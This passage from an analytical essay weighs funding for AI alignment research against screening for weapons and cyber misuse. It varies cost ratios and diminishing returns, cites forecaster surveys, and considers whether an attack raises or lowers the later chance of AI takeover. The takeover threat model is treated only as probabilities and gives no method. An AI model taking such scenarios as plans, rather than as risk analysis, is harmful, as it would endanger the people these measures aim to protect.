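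The business-as-usual estimates from Saeri and colleagues for misalignment and for weapons and cyberattacks give a *k* of about 0.8 at a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the experts are right about that ratio, measures against misuse have the advantage at this threshold. But financial losses alone could meet the threshold, so many of the misalignment cases may be expensive failures rather than takeovers.

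### If the measures don't cost the same

Equal cost was a convenience. If alignment research costs *r* times as much as screening, the fair comparison is the score per dollar, and the critical *k* becomes:

(*a*₁ × *r* − *a*₂) ÷ (*b*₂ − *b*₁ × *r*)

At *r* = 5 it rises from 1.94 to 19.5. The rankings by deaths and by extinction then differ when the chance of takeover is between about 0.001% and 0.07%, and someone counting events would choose screening no matter how likely takeover was.

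At *r* = 10, the denominator of the formula reaches zero. Screening would then reduce takeover risk by as much per dollar as alignment research does, and misuse by far more, so it would rank first under every goal. Alignment research would rank first under every goal if it cost less than an eighth as much as screening. The rankings can differ only between those two limits, so if the difference in cost is large enough, the ranking is the same whichever goal is chosen.

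Costs also depend on how much others have already spent. Suppose each further unit of spending on a measure achieves half as much as the one before. At a 10% chance of takeover, successive units of alignment research prevent 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5 million expected deaths, while a first unit of screening prevents about 8 million. A funder minimizing deaths would buy four units of alignment research before turning to screening, as would a funder preventing extinction. A funder who counted events would buy two units of screening before turning to alignment research. All three would eventually fund both measures, in different amounts.

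Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as AI catastrophe, but gave AI the largest share when they had an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers to allocate. When the organizers asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything, their final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded compared with nuclear risk. A ranking of where the next dollar should go can therefore differ from a ranking of which measures matter most overall, even under a single goal.

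### If one threat leads to the other

The model treats an attack and a takeover as unrelated, which they probably aren't. An attack might do the kind of lasting damage that Beckstead described. If each attack raised the later chance of takeover by a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause four million expected deaths on top of the million it kills directly, and its chance of leading to extinction would rise from one in a million to about one in 4,000.

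Both changes make screening more valuable, but the second has a much larger effect. The rankings by deaths and by extinction risk would then differ only if the chance of takeover were between 0.027% and 0.034%. The range becomes this narrow because most of the harm from an attack would come through takeover, so extinction would account for a similar share of the deaths from either threat.

A tenth of a point is a guess, though forecasters have suggested much larger links between AI risk and other disasters. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 25%, but at 40% if major powers declared war on each other by 2030 and the war lasted at least a year. Such a war would be far bigger than most terrorist attacks, and part of the increase may reflect what participants would learn about the world from the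 war rather than what the war would cause.

An attack could also lower the later chance of takeover. Some of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If an attack lowered the chance of takeover by a tenth of a percentage point, by the same arithmetic it would save three million lives on balance. This calculation does not justify letting an attack happen, because the political reaction to one is very hard to predict, and a government can adopt the same rules without waiting for a disaster.
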